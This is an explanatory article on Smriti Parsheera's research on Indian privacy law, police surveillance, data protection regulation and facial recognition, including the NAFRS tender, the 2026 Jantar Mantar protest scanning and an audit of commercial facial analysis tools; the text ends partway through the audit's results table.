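# Smriti Parsheera on AI regulation, facial recognition and data governance in India

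## What does Smriti Parsheera want from India's privacy and data protection law?

Smriti Parsheera is an Indian lawyer and policy researcher who writes about privacy, data governance, digital access and technology regulation. Parsheera studied law at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore and at the University of Pennsylvania, and held research posts at the Competition Commission of India and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). CyberBRICS's profile, *Smriti Parsheera*, also lists work on the research staff of the Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission, a government body that proposed a rewrite of India's financial laws. According to the digital rights group SFLC.in, Parsheera helped set up and then led the technology policy work at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), a research institute in New Delhi. Parsheera then held a fellowship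 with the CyberBRICS Project at FGV Law School in Brazil, and in 2023 published *Private and Controversial*, an edited book on public health and privacy in India. As an Interledger Foundation ambassador in 2024–25, Parsheera studied digital and financial inclusion in Lahaul-Spiti, a remote Himalayan district that is Parsheera's native region, according to the foundation's profile, *Smriti Parsheera*.

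Parsheera's main writings on privacy law date from 2017 to 2020, and most are co-written. Parsheera and her co-authors accept that police and intelligence agencies need personal data, but they object to a state that writes data protection rules for companies and then exempts itself. They want outside control by a judge who approves surveillance before it starts and a regulator that ministers do not pick.

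### The Puttaswamy test

The legal basis for all of this is *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, which the Supreme Court decided on 24 August 2017. The case grew out of a challenge to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme. In 2015 the Attorney General argued that the Constitution guarantees no right to privacy, because benches of eight and six judges had refused to recognise one decades earlier. The question therefore went to a bench of nine judges, who all signed an order declaring privacy a fundamental right, part of the right to life and personal liberty in Article 21 and of the other freedoms in Part III of the Constitution.

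They did not agree on how to tell a lawful intrusion from an unlawful one. The judgment has six opinions and runs to 547 pages. Bhandari, Kak and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of Puttaswamy*, with Parsheera as one of four co-authors, worked out what binds later courts by counting judges. Justice Chandrachud wrote for four of the nine, so any point on which one more judge agreed with him commands a majority. On the test for intrusions the fifth vote came from Justice Kaul. Read together, the two opinions give four steps:

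1. **Legality.** A law must authorise the intrusion.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The law must pursue a proper state goal, such as national security or the protection of revenue.
3. **Proportionality.** Chandrachud asked for a rational link between the goal and the means. Kaul asked that the extent of the interference match the need for it.
4. **Procedural guarantees.** There must be safeguards against abuse. Only Kaul listed this step.

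Bhandari and colleagues concluded that a majority had adopted the European standard of proportionality. That seems a little generous, since they also observe that Chandrachud stopped short of the strict European version, under which the state must choose the least restrictive means. They had better support for their conclusion that any intrusion must at least follow a "just, fair and reasonable" procedure under Article 21.

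The difference matters because much of what Parsheera later asked for (judicial approval, notice to the person being watched, oversight bodies) is procedural, and only one judge supported the explicit procedural step. Article 21's requirement of fair procedure supports these demands better, and Parsheera and colleagues mostly relied on it.

### Police and intelligence agencies

*Use of personal data by intelligence and law enforcement agencies* (2018), by Rishab Bailey, Vrinda Bhandari, Parsheera and Faiza Rahman, assesses Indian surveillance law against the Puttaswamy test. The same four later commented on each draft of the data protection law. A companion post, *Placing surveillance reforms in the data protection debate* (2018), summarises the paper's findings. India had no general statute on what its intelligence agencies could do. Agencies drew their powers from the Telegraph Act of 1885,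 the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the Criminal Procedure Code. To intercept communications, an agency applied to the home secretary, who is a civil servant. A review committee within the executive checked the approval afterwards.

Parsheera and Jha (2020), in *Cross-Border Data Access for Law Enforcement*, cite a right-to-information reply according to which the central government alone was issuing about 7,500 to 9,000 telephone interception orders a month. That is 250 to 300 a day, too many for any senior official to consider individually. They also cite 2013 news reports that two police agencies in the state of Himachal Pradesh had tapped 1,371 phones, although the home secretary had authorised 171.

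The four co-authors proposed eleven changes. The central one would require a specialised court, or the judicial members of an independent body, to approve each surveillance request beforehand, or soon afterwards in an emergency. Unless the judicial body agreed to a delay, the agency would have to tell the person concerned once the surveillance ended, and that person could then go to court. Agencies would employ privacy officers and publish statistics. Courts would refuse illegally collected evidence. Indian courts could admit such evidence at the time, so officers lost little by ignoring the rules.

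Judicial approval would not be enough by itself. The co-authors acknowledge that the secret American court for foreign intelligence surveillance has drawn criticism for its lack of transparency. The number of requests is also a problem, because a court facing 300 a day would be in much the same position as the home secretary. The proposal therefore depends on another of their recommendations, a "risk-based approach" in which agencies focus limited resources on credible threats and make fewer requests.

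### The exemptions, from the 2018 draft to the 2023 Act

While the Puttaswamy case was still before the Court, the government appointed a committee under a retired judge, B.N. Srikrishna, to draft a data protection law. The committee reported on 27 July 2018. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, its main idea was that anyone who holds personal data has a relationship of trust with the person the data describes. This is the origin of the Indian term "data fiduciary", which means a public or private body that decides why and how to process personal data.

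The committee's draft exempted work on state security and on criminal offences from most duties, provided the processing was lawful, necessary and proportionate. In *Response to the Draft Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018*, Bailey, Bhandari and colleagues (2018) asked who would decide whether the processing was necessary. The committee's report had proposed that district judges hear intelligence requests in closed session and that a parliamentary committee review them later. But the committee left both measures out of its draft because it thought they belonged in a separate law on intelligence agencies. The co-authors agreed that a data protection statute was the wrong place for a complete overhaul of surveillance law, but argued that surveillance was already going on and that the draft could have amended the Telegraph Act and the Information Technology Act straight away, as it did with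 other laws.

The Personal Data Protection Bill introduced in December 2019 was considerably worse on this point. Section 35 let the central government exempt any agency from the entire law whenever it thought this "necessary or expedient". The 2018 draft had allowed a security exemption on only one ground, the security of the state. The 2019 Bill added others, including public order, which Indian courts read more broadly, and dropped the proportionality condition. Bailey, Bhandari and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on the draft Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019*, wanted the section deleted. If Parliament kept it, they asked for judicial oversight, a return to the single ground and an express proportionality test. They also wanted basic duties such as data security to apply to every agency, even exempt ones. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, objected on similar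 lines. Sinha, Hickok and colleagues (2020) argued in its *General Comments to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* that an executive notification cannot set aside a fundamental right.

Section 36 drew less attention but affected more of daily life. It exempted processing to prevent or investigate any offence "or any other contravention of any law". Bailey and colleagues pointed out that these words could cover a breach of contract. They also noted that the exemption was not limited to the state, so a private person could put cameras in a public place and claim to be preventing crime. They proposed limiting it to public authorities and to offences that carry at least three years in prison. Seven months later, Parsheera and Jha suggested five years instead, because a three-year threshold would still include theft.

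The government justifies the exemptions on the grounds it wrote into them: sovereignty, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries, public order and the detection of crime. They also have a practical basis, since police cannot realistically ask a suspect for consent. Parsheera does not dispute this. Parsheera and Jha expected the state to pass the first two Puttaswamy steps fairly easily but to fail on proportionality because of a lack of independent oversight.

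Parliament never passed the 2019 Bill. A joint committee reported on it in December 2021, the government withdrew it in August 2022, and a new draft appeared that November, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023*. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) became law in August 2023. Parsheera and colleagues had objected to the earlier versions, but their main objection still applies. The 2023 Bill lets the government issue a notification exempting its own bodies' data processing for state security and public order, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Summary Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2023*. Such an exemption could cover police databases of faces as well as phone records. Srikrishna himself told a newspaper that the exemptions caused "great concern", The Hindu's *Data Protection Bill* reported.

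### A regulator at arm's length

Writing about the 2019 Bill for the news site MediaNama, Parsheera (2020) argued that rights against the state are worth little if the state controls whoever enforces them. She gave the example of someone who finds and reports an unencrypted database naming every beneficiary of a public subsidy scheme. The regulator must then decide whether to make the department tell those people, and whether to seek a penalty of up to 15 crore rupees (150 million). Parsheera asked whether it would do so if its head were a former civil servant selected by three serving civil servants. The Bill provided for such a selection committee, whereas the 2018 draft had put a Supreme Court judge in charge. She noted that former bureaucrats already ran the banking, securities, insurance and telecom regulators.

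Letting judges choose the regulator would not fully solve the problem in this example because, as Parsheera concedes, no regulator could easily order a department to stop processing the data it needs to pay subsidies.

Between them, the 2018 and 2020 submissions describe the body that Parsheera and colleagues wanted:

- **Appointments.** A committee under the Chief Justice or a nominee would choose the members, with the Leader of the Opposition and two experts on it alongside the Cabinet Secretary. It would publish its votes and deliberations.
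- **Independence.** Part-time members from outside government would sit beside the full-time ones. The government could not cut members' pay, and could not issue directions about a live investigation.
- **Rule-making.** Before making a regulation, the authority would publish the problem, the options and their costs and benefits, and then answer the comments it received. Urgent rules would lapse after six months unless a consultation had begun.
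- **Complaints.** A separate ombudsman would hear individual complaints, since a flood of them might mean that the regulator itself had failed.

Much of this comes from financial regulation. Parsheera and her co-authors cite the Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission, her former employer, in support of both independence and separating complaint handling from supervision. Parsheera also noted that the 2019 Bill allowed prosecutions only when the regulator complained, and that the Supreme Court had struck down a similar clause in the Aadhaar Act because it left victims without a remedy.

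The Data Protection Board that the 2023 Act created looks very different. ThePrint observed that the 2022 draft replaced an independent regulator with a government-appointed board. In *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* (2023), the digital rights organisation Access Now objected that the government would set the Board's size, membership and terms of service while frequently appearing before it as a party. Siddiqui (2026) raised the same concern in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*.

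The outcome on rule-making is more mixed. The information technology ministry wrote the rules under the Act, though it published a draft in January 2025 and took comments. India has in a sense separated writing rules from hearing complaints, but it gave the rule-writing to the government, whereas Parsheera and colleagues had wanted an independent authority to do it.

### What is in force in December 2026

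Rather little of the law is in force so far. The ministry published the final rules in mid-November 2025, to take effect in stages over eighteen months. Taxscan's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* lists rules 1, 2 and 17 to 21 as effective at once, and the government established the Board on paper at the same time. According to Verma's *DPDP Dilemma* (2026), rule 4 took effect on 13 November 2026. It opens registration for consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw their consent.

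The main duties of data fiduciaries and the penalties for breaking them take effect in May 2027. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, gives the date as 13 May, while the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* gives 14 May. Until the phase-in ends, a narrower set of data rules from 2011 stays in force, as Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* explains.

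Parsheera worried in 2020 about a captive regulator, but so far the Board has no members. The ministry advertised for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, and an official told the Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026) that it had not finalised the appointments by 14 November. Companies could apply to register with the Board even though it had no members to consider their applications. Courts had also been referring litigants to it, according to Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*.

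### Does notice and consent work?

Consent managers make sense only if people understand what they are agreeing to. Bailey, Parsheera and colleagues (2019), in *Disclosures in privacy policies*, tested how well people understood the policies of Google, Flipkart, Paytm, WhatsApp and Uber as they stood in March 2018. They gave each of 155 students at five universities in and around New Delhi a printed copy of one policy, picked at random, and ten questions about it. Some answers were plain in the text, and others took careful reading and some inference.

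The average score was 5.3 out of 10, ranging from 4.6 for WhatsApp to 5.9 for Uber. About 76% of students correctly answered a question on what data the company collects, and 68% correctly answered one on sharing data with the government. They did worse on the harder questions and had particular trouble with terms the policies did not define, such as "third party" and "affiliate".

The team also ran a standard readability formula, which scores a text by the length of its words and sentences, with higher scores meaning easier text. The policies scored between 16 and 41, compared with about 65 for *Reader's Digest*. Uber's policy had the worst readability score but the best quiz result. Its clear headings and margin summaries for each section may have helped, but with only about 31 readers per policy, a 1.3-point gap in quiz scores is too small to support any firm conclusion.

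These scores probably overstate how well the system works. The students were educated, read English and had the policy in front of them in a classroom. Only 10 to 15% of Indians speak English, according to the figure used in the study, and only Google, of the five companies, offered its policy in another language. Bailey and colleagues concluded that consent needs better drafting and design. That is plausible, but they did not test a rewritten policy. They also note that users must usually accept the whole contract or go without the service, which clearer wording would not change.

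### Data held abroad

Foreign companies hold much of the evidence that Indian police want. Partly to make access easier for criminal investigations, the Srikrishna Committee proposed localisation, a legal duty to store data inside the country. Its draft required a copy of all personal data to be kept in India and "critical" data to be kept only there. Bailey and colleagues argued in their 2018 response that the committee had shown no privacy gain to weigh against the burdens on business and free expression, and that contractual rules could protect data abroad with less intrusion. Parsheera and Jha added that local storage exposes people to more unchecked surveillance at home. The 2019 Bill narrowed the duty to sensitive and critical data. The 2023 Bill instead lets data leave India unless the government has restricted the destination country. On this issue the law moved a good way towards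 Parsheera's position, although the government can impose restrictions without the public cost-benefit analysis that Bailey and colleagues had in mind.

In her paper with Prateek Jha, who was a researcher at the think tank Carnegie India, Parsheera looks for a better way to get the same evidence. Under section 91 of the Criminal Procedure Code, the officer in charge of an Indian police station could write directly to an American company for a suspect's messages, without going to a judge. American law lets the company voluntarily hand over subscriber details and other records, but bars it from releasing the content of stored messages to a foreign police force on request. To get that content, India has to use its mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States. American officials then ask an American court for an order, and the court must find reasonable grounds to believe that the messages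 are relevant to the investigation. A 2013 White House review put the average wait at ten months. Where no treaty exists, an Indian court can send a formal letter of request, which tends to be even slower.

Some of the delay starts in India. Companies told Parsheera and Jha they had received requests that lacked details, came from private email accounts, or were made under a provision the Supreme Court had already struck down. The paper therefore recommends standard forms and a single secure platform, which India could introduce on its own.

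For the longer term the paper weighs three routes. Countries could repair the treaties, which needs every partner's agreement. They could create an international authority to vet requests, as a United Nations rapporteur had suggested, but governments had shown little interest. Or they could let police in one country send binding requests straight to companies in another. Three such schemes existed or were under negotiation in 2020:

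| | US–UK agreement | Draft protocol to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime | Draft EU e-evidence regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Content (including live communications), traffic data, subscriber details | Subscriber details only | Stored content and other records, no live interception |
| Offences | Maximum sentence of three years or more | Any specific criminal case | Any offence for subscriber and access data, three years or more for the rest |
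| Approval | Court or other independent authority, possibly after the request | An authority each country chooses, which may be the police | Judge for content and transactional data, prosecutor sufficient for the rest |
| Notice to the person | Not required | Not required | Required, with delay allowed |

Parsheera and Jha thought direct access was the most realistic route, but they did not want India simply to accept terms set by others. They proposed that a task force of officials, companies, civil society and legal experts draft India's own model agreement in public, as the country had done for investment treaties. The agreement would cover only offences that carry at least five years in prison. A judge or similarly independent authority would have to approve each request beforehand, the person concerned would eventually be told, and the company could refuse on grounds set out in the agreement.

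India could not have met these terms in 2020, nor those of the CLOUD Act, the American law under which the United States makes such agreements. That law requires independent review of each order, and Indian police were issuing section 91 orders by themselves. Parsheera and Jha thought the wish for an agreement might push India into the surveillance reforms it had put off. But they also saw a risk that American officials, who have wide discretion in deciding whether a partner country qualifies, would approve India before it made those reforms. People in India would then lose the protection that American courts now give their messages, and no Indian judge would provide it instead.

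## What is wrong, in Parsheera's view, with how India adopts facial recognition?

Indian police forces were using facial recognition technology (FRT) while the government was still working on a data protection law. FRT software compares a face with one stored image to check a claimed identity, or with many to identify someone. In 2019 Parsheera wrote a working paper on its spread for the Data Governance Network, a group of Indian research organisations. *Facial recognition technologies in India* (Parsheera, 2020) set out the argument in shorter form. She objected that public bodies and companies were adopting FRT without a robust data protection law or any public consultation, and that nobody had systematically weighed its drawbacks against its benefits. Police use worried her most, because the state has so much more power than the people it identifies.

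She sorted the uses into four functions:

| Function | What the software does | Indian example in January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Checks that people are who they claim to be | Student attendance at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi |
| Access control | Checks that a person may enter a place or use a service | DigiYatra, a boarding scheme then on trial at three airports |
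| Security and surveillance | Searches for suspects or missing people | The national police system that the home ministry had put out to tender |
| Commercial uses | Recognises customers, or guesses their age and gender | Payments and reward points at Chaayos, a chain of tea cafés |

The harm a facial recognition error does depends on how the software is used. If it fails to recognise someone entitled to a welfare benefit, that person goes without the benefit. If police software wrongly matches a passer-by to a suspect, the passer-by may face questioning, embarrassment or harassment.

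### Five concerns

On transparency, Parsheera objects that people rarely know when or why an agency is using FRT on them. They cannot find out which photographs the developers trained the software on, which images it searches, how often it errs or why the agency chose that vendor. She describes a Florida case in which a court convicted a man of selling drugs after an algorithm put him at the top of a list of possible matches, with "one star of confidence". The man never learned how the software had ranked him or who else was on the list, so he could not argue that one of the others was the seller.

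Parsheera is concerned about privacy because a face is permanent and usually visible. She cites researchers who used faces to link people's dating profiles to their social media accounts. Such linking takes away people's choice to give their name in one setting and stay anonymous in another. Some will avoid meetings and marches if they expect cameras there. When protesters in Hong Kong covered their faces, the authorities restricted masks, which also affects people who cover their faces for religious or practical reasons.

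Facial recognition becomes less accurate when the two images being compared differ in lighting, angle or the person's age, and even less accurate when the subject is not cooperating, as on CCTV. But Parsheera acknowledged that the best algorithms in American government tests had come close to perfect recognition, while others had error rates above 50% in the same scenario.

Bias is a separate problem, since software can be accurate on average and still fail some groups far more often than others. Parsheera accepted that more varied training data would help, but she did not think it would do much to reduce injustice in the institutions that use the software. A police force that treats one community unfairly will keep doing so with a better algorithm. She also noted that software that classifies every face as male or female disadvantages transgender people.

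The last concern is that laboratory accuracy figures do not reflect the conditions in which facial recognition is used. Tamil Nadu planned to use it to take attendance in government schools, and Gujarat planned the same for teachers. In a village school, the system has to cope with power cuts, network failures, missing devices and whoever holds power locally. India had already run into these ordinary problems with Aadhaar fingerprint checks.

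### The national police system

The National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), an agency of the home ministry, invited bids for the National Automated Facial Recognition System (NAFRS) in June 2019. Panoptic's *NCRB's National Automated Facial Recognition System*, a page by the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group in Delhi, gives the estimated budget as 308 crore rupees (about 3 billion). The system would let police across the country search a central store of faces for a match to a photograph, sketch or video image. An officer could also photograph someone in the street with a phone and get a result from the server, according to The Wire's *Govt Extends Bidding Deadline for Facial Recognition Project a Third Time*.

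Parsheera was most troubled by where the stored images could come from. The tender listed the police's crime-tracking network, the passport authorities, the national fingerprint bureau, the government's portal for missing children and "any other image database available with police / other entity". Parsheera took the last item to mean that virtually every database in the country could feed the system.

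IFF sent the bureau a legal notice demanding that it withdraw the tender. The bureau's reply, dated 5 November 2019, described a much narrower project. It said the main use would be to identify recovered children, unidentified people and dead bodies. The bureau would not take images from public CCTV unless the footage was part of a crime scene, and it would not connect the system to Aadhaar. The software would only automate the comparison officers already made between a suspect's photograph and police files, and investigators would have to check every match against other facts.

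Parsheera wrote that even if the reply was true, the project's design and scale made "mission creep" likely, meaning that police would gradually find new uses for the system once they had it. There were also good reasons to doubt the reply. Bureau officials emailed IFF soon afterwards to recall it, D'Cunha reports in *NCRB finally responds to legal notice on facial recognition*. The bureau also promoted the system as a way to pick out rioters and "those who are in the mob" from CCTV recordings, a very different use from identifying lost children, as quoted in Biometric Update's *India set to stand up world's largest government facial recognition database*.

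In June 2020 the bureau put part of its assurance in writing when it cancelled the tender and issued a new one that ruled out any connection to CCTV cameras. But the new tender also replaced the list of image sources with the phrase "dynamic police databases", which is no clearer. It let police add images from crime scenes and dropped the international technical standards that bidders previously had to meet. It is unclear how far the national system has progressed since then.

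Parsheera concluded that sweeping police use of FRT would fail the Supreme Court's Puttaswamy test. Her post does not take the test step by step. IFF did so for the revised tender, and its arguments vary in strength:

1. **Legality.** The bureau relied on a 2009 Cabinet note approving the police's crime-tracking network. D'Cunha answered that a Cabinet note records a government decision and is not a statute. Marda (2020), in *From Protests to Chai, Facial Recognition is Creeping up on us*, made the same point. This is the strongest objection, because the Court asked for a law and there was none.
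2. **Legitimate aim.** Solving crimes is plainly a proper goal. IFF argued that the system was nevertheless unnecessary because no facial recognition software is completely accurate. Few police methods would survive that standard, eyewitnesses included.
3. **Proportionality.** Images from a crime scene show everyone who was there, so the police would be treating bystanders as possible suspects. IFF cited the Supreme Court's later judgment on Aadhaar, which refused to let the government force everyone to link their bank accounts to the scheme in order to catch money launderers.
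4. **Procedural guarantees.** No independent body would supervise the system. The only safeguards would be in a standard operating procedure for the police.

### Missing children and banned protests

The best argument for police use is a case Parsheera herself describes. In April 2018 the Delhi High Court directed the Delhi Police to use FRT to trace missing children. Officers compared photographs of missing children with those of more than 45,000 children in children's homes, and reportedly identified close to 3,000. They did this within days, according to DW's *India setting up world's biggest facial recognition system*.

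Parsheera calls this "certainly a positive outcome". But she asks whether the police would keep the data of the roughly 42,000 other children whose pictures went through the software without producing a match, and whether they could use it years later to investigate crimes. Children in care homes have done nothing to justify being in a police database, and they are poorly placed to object. The court could easily have fixed this problem by ordering the police to delete the unmatched images by a certain date.

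In her other example, officials use section 144 of the Criminal Procedure Code to ban assembly in a particular area, which makes it illegal to join even a peaceful protest there. The police could then use the 2019 Bill's exemption for investigations to identify the protesters by their faces. Section 91 of the Code let them demand any "document or other thing" for an investigation. With both powers, they could compare pictures of the crowd with student cards, driving licences and passport records.

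None of this would make the search constitutional. Parsheera's point is that a proportionality rule in the statute would require the police to justify each use of facial recognition before they start, rather than leaving a protester to find out about the search, go to court and prove that it was unconstitutional, probably long after the protest is over.

The Delhi Police had already moved in this direction. By December 2019 they were extracting faces from film of protests against a new citizenship law to pick out "habitual protesters" and "rowdy elements", according to The Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify 'habitual protesters'*. They had also filmed everyone entering a rally held by the prime minister and compared their faces with those from the protests within five seconds. The police had gone from looking for missing children to screening political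 crowds in about twenty months. This is good evidence for Parsheera's prediction, although it concerns one city's police and not the national system.

### Why better software would not settle the matter

Parsheera expected engineers to solve many of the accuracy problems. She therefore described good technical performance as a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition for using FRT. An unreliable system harms people without any benefit, but several of her concerns would remain even if the software never made a mistake. For example, a flawless system would identify every person at a banned protest, which would make the threat to free assembly worse. She wanted a framework for assessing every use of FRT, including whether it is suitable and proportionate in that setting and what risks it brings.

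This makes her case sturdier than IFF's argument from necessity, which weakens each time the algorithms improve. A drawback is that people can reasonably disagree about proportionality, whereas testers can measure an error rate. The post does not explain who would decide what is proportionate, or how.

Parsheera also thought that a data protection law, even a good one, would not cover the companies that make the software. Such a law places its duties on data fiduciaries, and when a police force buys a system, the police force is the fiduciary. The law does not require the vendor to disclose its training data, how its model works or how often it produces false matches. Without those facts, outsiders cannot check the system for errors or bias.

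The post calls for ways to force disclosure but doesn't name one. An obvious way is through government contracts, because an agency can refuse to buy from a company that won't publish its error rates. The NCRB instead removed the technical standards from its tender. Parsheera later gave detailed comments on Jauhar and Vipra's 2021 paper about vendors, *Private Sector Provision of Facial Recognition Technology for Law Enforcement in India*. Jauhar and Vipra found that procurement was opaque and that private incentives were influencing policy, according to Biometric Update's *What is the private sector's role in facial recognition use*.

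### Between a ban and the government's case

Amnesty International wants Indian police to stop buying and using FRT altogether. Its campaigners write in *Facial Recognition Can Amplify Discriminatory Policing and Threaten the Right to Protest* that "no amount of legal safeguards" can make the technology compatible with human rights. Parsheera does not go that far in her post. She is willing to judge uses one at a time, and she approves of the result of using FRT to search for missing children, which a complete ban would have prevented.

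In practice, Parsheera's position is closer to Amnesty's than it looks. She wrote that a robust data protection law must come before any adoption of FRT, by the state or by companies. Most of India's data protection law is not yet in force, and its exemptions can cover the police. On a strict reading, her conditions would have ruled out nearly everything the police have done with FRT so far. The main difference is that Amnesty thinks safeguards could never work, while Parsheera's position depends on India eventually adopting some.

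India has few police officers for its population, and officials argue that FRT helps the police do more, as NDTV reported. Their claim that the software merely automates an existing procedure is less convincing, because it makes possible a kind of search that did not exist before. NAFRS was to handle 10 million images at first and up to 50 million later, more than any officer could look through by hand.

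### Airports and other civilian uses

DigiYatra lets air passengers pass through airport checks by showing their face. Parsheera discusses it only briefly in the post. She classes it as access control, notes that it was voluntary, and says such schemes are meant to shorten queues and reduce staff. Her general demand still applies here, so airports should test these benefits openly and count the drawbacks too.

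NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, chose DigiYatra as the case study for a 2022 discussion paper on FRT. It wanted clearer safeguards for passengers' data, according to Biometric Update's *Think tank calls for privacy safeguards on use of facial recognition systems*. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi research group, did the study with NITI Aayog funding, and a version appeared as *Adopting the Framework* (2024).

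The government defended the scheme in Parliament in March 2025 (Ministry of Civil Aviation, *Digi Yatra Biometric Boarding Policy*, 2025). A minister said that DigiYatra cannot work without facial data, but passengers who do not want to use it can use the manual process. An official security audit had found that the scheme followed all industry best practices, and the government had no plans to extend it to hotels or trains.

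The member who raised the question had asked for the audit's findings but got only that general verdict. She had also asked why airports were not telling passengers about an option without facial biometrics. The minister confirmed that the manual route exists but did not explain how passengers would learn of it. Consent to DigiYatra is meaningful only if people know they can refuse and refusing does not delay them too much. Parsheera's fifth concern applies here, because airport staff and queues can determine whether passengers are able to refuse in practice, whatever the policy.

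### The July 2026 protests

In July 2026, a movement called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) led student protests at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site, after a medical entrance exam paper was leaked. The Delhi Police placed four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits, according to Mehrotra's *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (2026). They also used surveillance vans and smart glasses, according to *The Surveillance State Comes to India's Gen Z Protests*, by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a research group.

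This was close to the situation Parsheera had imagined in 2020, except that she had expected the police to rely on an exemption from the data protection law. They did not need one because the law's main duties were not yet in force.

The police told the Supreme Court in August that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that they denied watching the crowd indiscriminately. They argued that the system does not create or keep profiles of peaceful protesters who have no criminal record. Police sources told Mehrotra that it does not use Aadhaar and searches only the force's own files. CSOH said a screen in one van might have been drawing on wider national databases, but acknowledged that the video was too short to tell.

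Even by the police's account, the cameras scanned every face that came into view. The software must measure a face and compare it with the files to establish that the person is not in them. The police may well discard the results for people who are not in the files, but they still ran an identity check on thousands of people they did not suspect of anything.

In response, the central government told the Delhi High Court that police film every protest and that claiming privacy in a public place was "ironical", according to Thapliyal (2026), in *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*. But Parsheera argued earlier that strangers in a crowd can see a protester's face without learning the protester's name, and that FRT takes away that anonymity.

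The list of matches wrongly included at least 25 people who were in jail at the time, according to the OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026). Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary for students preparing for civil service exams, reports that a newspaper had checked 205 names against police, prison and court records. Nearly all the names belonged to people accused of murder, attempted murder or rape.

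That is an error rate of at least 12% in the sample. The true rate could be much higher, because the check could expose a false match only if the person matched was in prison. But the sample's rate can't be applied to all 2,873, since people accused of murder are more likely than most to be in custody. The system also produced 21 of the 25 false matches on one day, 25 July, which may point to a particular fault rather than a steady rate of error.

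According to Civilsdaily, the police disclosed in 2022, in reply to an information request, that they treat a similarity score of 80% as a match. That score does not mean there is an 80% chance that they have the right person. The police say they do not act on a match until officers confirm that the person was there. That is a sensible rule, but they have published no standard for the confirmation, and people on the list are not told that they are on it.

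The police also told the Court that their files cover only people accused of serious offences. But 1,884 of the 2,873 fell into a residual category of other offences, and the affidavit did not make clear how many had been convicted of anything. Even correct matches are questionable, because a person with a police record is as free as anyone else to attend a lawful protest.

On 13 August the Supreme Court agreed to hear a petition by A.A. Rahim, an opposition member of Parliament, according to The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026). Rahim argues that no statute, including the 2022 law on identifying people in criminal cases, authorises biometric surveillance of people at a protest. The police replied that they hold the biometrics of accused people lawfully. Even if they do, permission to keep a suspect's photograph does not obviously include permission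 to scan a crowd for a match. Rahim wants the Court to stop indiscriminate scanning until Parliament passes a law on it, and to make the authorities disclose which databases and vendors they used.

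## How accurately do facial analysis tools read Indian faces?

Vendors in India do not have to disclose how often their facial recognition software makes mistakes. In *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya* (2021), technology policy researchers Gaurav Jain and Smriti Parsheera therefore measured some of these mistakes themselves by running photographs of 32,184 Indian election candidates through four commercial products. They studied facial processing, the broader category that includes facial recognition. They tested whether the software could find a face in a picture and correctly guess the person's gender and age, but not whether it could tell one person from another.

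They modelled it on *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm behind Face++ on 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians. The classifiers misclassified light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was over 20% for one classifier and over 34% for the other two, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*. The parliamentarians came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and Parsheera noticed that none were Indian, as she explains in Scroll.in's *Facial recognition technology isn't wholly accurate at reading Indian faces, find researchers*.

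Existing collections of Indian faces could not fill the gap because they consisted largely of students, city volunteers and film stars, and most covered only a limited number of people.

### Election candidates as test subjects

The Election Commission of India publishes election candidates' affidavits and photographs. Jain and Parsheera collected 49,346 records from elections held between May 2019 and November 2020. This period included a general election, so the records covered every state. They removed duplicates, entries with missing or impossible details, and 15 images that at least one tool could not process. That left 28,646 men, 3,524 women and 14 people registered as third gender, a legal category that includes transgender people and the hijra community. The candidates were aged 18 to 100.

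Earlier audits had covered three of the tools (Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++). Jain and Parsheera added a fourth, FaceX, from a company in Bengaluru, because earlier research suggested that algorithms do better on faces from the region where their developers work. They treated each candidate's declared gender and age as the correct answer.

Jain and Parsheera did not ask the candidates for consent. The 2019 data protection bill would have allowed this, but they also relied on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity", which holds that a use of information should respect the norms of the setting it came from. Candidates choose public life, and the Commission publishes their affidavits so that citizens can inspect them. Jain and Parsheera concede that this does not amount to agreeing to a facial processing audit. They left out party and financial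 details, printed no faces and kept the assembled dataset private, but they released their code and the tools' outputs so that others could check the results.

This is a reasonable position for research that identifies nobody. The audit still carried a risk, because it had to send the photographs to the four companies and none of these safeguards controls what the companies do with them.

### What the tools got wrong

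| Tool | Faces not detected | Gender errors |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 0.05% (about 16 people) | Women's rate 2.14 points above men's |
| Microsoft Azure Face | 3.17% (about 1,020 people) | Women's rate above men's |
| Face++ | Between Amazon's rate and Microsoft's | 14.68% of women, almost no men |
| FaceX | 2.7% (865 people) | About 10.5% of women, 1.35% of men |

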